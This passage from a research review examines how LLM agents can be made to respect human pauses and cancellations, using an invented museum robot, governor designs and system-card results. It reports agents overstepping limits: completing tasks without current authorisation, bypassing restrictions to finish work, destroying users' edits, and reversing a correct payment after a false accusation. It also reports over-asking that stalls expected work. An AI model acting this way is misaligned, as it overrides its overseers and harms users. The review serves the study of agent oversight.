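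Fan and Lan review ten older architectures, including BDI, along with eight general frameworks for language-model agents and 42 more specialised systems. They grade how far each modern system has adopted an older mechanism, from D0 for resemblance alone to D4 for a mechanism that improves with experience. A stored record of an intention earns D2, while D3 requires a trigger that carries out the change. A "paused" note that the model can read and ignore is at D2, whereas a pause that blocks the command to charge is at D3. Fan and Lan observe that systems often get stuck between these two levels because the record does not control what the agent does.

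They propose a persistent record with seven fields. The museum entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the museum robot |
|---|---|
| Committed goal | Keep the battery at or above 20% |
| Rationale | The robot has to clean and patrol |
| Plan | Drive to the nearest charger |
| Continuation condition | The robot is in service |
| Reconsideration triggers | A message from the technician, or two failed attempts to charge |
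| Authority | The technician may suspend the goal, and the curator may end it |
| Termination status | Not ended |

A separate program, the governor, then decides what happens. In a simplified form of their notation,

a = G(x, p)

where x is the stored state, including this record, p is the model's proposal and a is the action that the governor G authorises. If the technician has suspended the goal and the model proposes driving to the charger, G can return "stay put".

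Fan and Lan found research prototypes with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, but none that combined all these ways of continuing and ending a commitment in a form other systems could reuse. Their grades are provisional, since they do not claim that independent coders agreed on them. The governor is an untested proposal, and they list ways it could fail, such as premature stopping and stale commitments. In the museum, for example, a stale record might keep charging suspended long after the technician had gone home.

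### Proposals from 2025

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, takes a similar approach and uses BDI to decide where to put the checks. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules outside the model control three steps:

1. An adoption filter determines when a possible goal becomes an intention, for example after a feasibility check or a person's approval.
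2. An execution monitor checks whether circumstances still support the intention.
3. A reconsideration policy sets how often, and on what signals, the agent makes a new plan.

Nowaczyk's example is an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. An overheating alert creates a task, the model suggests a cause and a remedy, and other components check the suggestion and simulate the result. If the risk is high enough, a supervisor program authorises a reversible reduction in the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person.

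In the museum example, an adoption filter that requires approval before each recharge would protect the technician even under option (a). It would also end unattended charging, so the programmer might require approval only when a service is due. Because alerts can create goals in this design, it shares a problem with Jadex. After the technician drops the charging goal, the next low-battery alert may create it again unless the filter checks whether the technician has already dropped it.

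Agiollo and Omicini are concerned that once a model performs well, its developers will treat explicit beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary and abandon them altogether. They follow Ricci and colleagues in calling this "eliminativism". It would leave operators without an explicit goal to suspend.

### Informing the model or blocking the action

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use a task record. The program can show it to the model as a checklist, convert it into an instruction at every turn, or block any tool call the record doesn't allow. The record marks each step as TODO, BLOCKED, DONE or CANCELLED and lists the finished steps that the user has authorised the agent to repeat.

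Under a strict gate, a technician who marks charging as CANCELLED does not have to rely on the model's judgment. But the categories suit projects that end. A maintenance goal requires the same repair repeatedly, so once charging was marked DONE, the robot would need new permission to charge again.

A pause can also fail because a model takes time to write its next action. If the technician changes the goal during that time, a command based on the old goal may still arrive afterwards. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes TaskVM, a system that numbers each period of a task. When the user pauses and revises the task, TaskVM increases the number and discards any action the model was still preparing under the old one. It cannot reverse actions already sent.

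*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in the servers that run the model. In a replay of recorded interruptions to coding agents, the paper's system released no obsolete output.

Both systems stop an old command but don't stop a new one with the same content. If the revised instructions still call for 20%, the model can read the gauge again and propose another trip to the charger.

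Results from *Revisable by Design* (2026) suggest that showing a model the change is only partly effective. In the experiment, DeepSeek-V3's tasks were revised while they were running. When the revision cancelled a requirement, an agent that simply saw the new version in its prompt scored 2.80 for quality, compared with 2.06 for an agent that ignored the revision and 4.94 for the ideal reference. Starting over raised the score to 3.46 but wasted 14.1 actions. *Revisable by Design* calls cancellation the easiest type of revision for every method, but its scores support this only for the ideal reference and the full restart.

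### Persisting with an unfinished task

Several findings from 2026 concern agents that carried on when they should have stopped. They are relevant to pausing an agent, but none involved an agent restoring a condition that a person had deliberately broken.

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers interact with OpenClaw agents for two weeks. One agent had the standing instruction to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when a message had been dealt with. The researchers eventually restricted it to unread mail. This looks like an over-eager maintenance goal, but the agent wasn't undoing anyone's change. The agents rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue goals of their own, and tended to ask for detailed instructions instead.

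*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose authority changed partway through a task. Their instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval for it still held. A GPT model completed 25 of 36 tasks without authorisation. With a tool for looking up the current status, it used the tool in 34 of the 36 runs, and unauthorised completions fell to 2. The other models checked in at most half of their runs and improved little. A lookup tool helps only if the model uses it, which is a reason to have a governor make the check instead.

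OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was over-persistent more often than its predecessor, sometimes bypassing restrictions to finish a task, though the absolute rate was low.

Agents can also undo correct work because they defer too readily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines what agents do after a false accusation. In one task, an agent has correctly sent a monthly payment of €12,000 to an authorised account, and the test records whether the accusation leads it to reverse the payment and send the money to an unverified account. Here the trigger is a person's complaint rather than a failed condition. Still, if a museum robot accepted every claim about its battery, a visitor could stop it as easily as the technician could.

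### Overwriting a person's changes

No published experiment or first-hand incident report from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the question in the battery test for a language-model agent with a standing task. The nearest measurements come from coding agents that share files with a user.

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex coding models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. It also instructed the model to clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing.

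OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on two kinds of test. The first measures whether a model avoids destructive actions. The second uses long, difficult coding sessions in which the agent has to undo its own work without losing the user's.

| Model (higher scores are better) | First test: avoiding destructive actions | Second test: perfect reversion | Second test: keeping the user's work |
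|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first test and worse on the second, so learning to leave a user's edits alone did not teach it to tell them apart from its own. A robot would face a similar task if it had to distinguish its own changes to its settings from the technician's.

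In a July 2026 version of the overwrite test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions but dropped them for GPT-5.6, which may explain some of the difference.

These tests show that agents do overwrite people's work, but not why. A coding agent may delete a user's edit by resetting a whole folder, even if nobody told it to keep the file in a particular state. The museum robot, by contrast, would charge because the technician's change had broken a condition it was told to maintain.

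More recent models may ask before they act. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and may stop when the user expected it to continue. OpenAI's launch announcement says that if the model gets no reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. The technician would welcome a question before the robot recharged, but a robot that treated every recharge as consequential could run flat overnight while waiting for an answer.

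OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports unintended outcomes in 3.4% of simulated workplace tasks, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt included a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. The categories include unauthorised purchases and destructive actions, but none specifically covers reversing a deliberate change. Testing for such reversals is becoming more relevant because OpenAI has used Astra to power always-on agents, called dots, since September 2026.

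### Changing the declaration instead of the world

A language model can also help to preserve a person's change. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, built a system called NSync for Terraform, a tool that configures cloud services from declarations in files. Like Argo CD, Terraform can overwrite an engineer's manual change the next time someone applies the files. NSync updates the files to match the change instead:

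1. It collects the log of commands that reached the cloud provider, whichever tool sent them.
2. A language model filters out noise, such as resources that someone created and then deleted, and infers what the engineer meant to change.
3. The model writes an update to the declaration, using tools that can read the cloud configuration but not alter it.

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 manual changes across five Terraform projects. NSync produced a correct update on the first attempt in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a general-purpose Claude agent. Within three attempts, NSync succeeded in 97% of cases and the Claude agent in 71%.

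The experiment measures how well a model can reconstruct what somebody changed. NSync's task is to keep manual changes, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the model can tell that a change was deliberate. In the museum, a program of this kind might respond to an unplugged robot by lowering the 20% threshold. That would suit the technician who unplugged it on purpose, but if a visitor had stumbled and unplugged it, the program would have changed its rule because of an accident.

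Testing the missing question, whether an agent distinguishes deliberate from accidental unplugging, would need pairs of runs with the same standing task and the same low reading, differing only in the evidence about the cause. An agent that recharged in 95% of both the accidental and the deliberate cases would be acting like a fixed rule, while one that recharged in 95% of the accidental cases and 5% of the deliberate ones would be telling them apart and deferring to the technician. In a third set of runs, the prompt could state outright that the technician had unplugged the robot on purpose. If the agent still recharged, a wrong inference about the cause could not explain its failure to defer.
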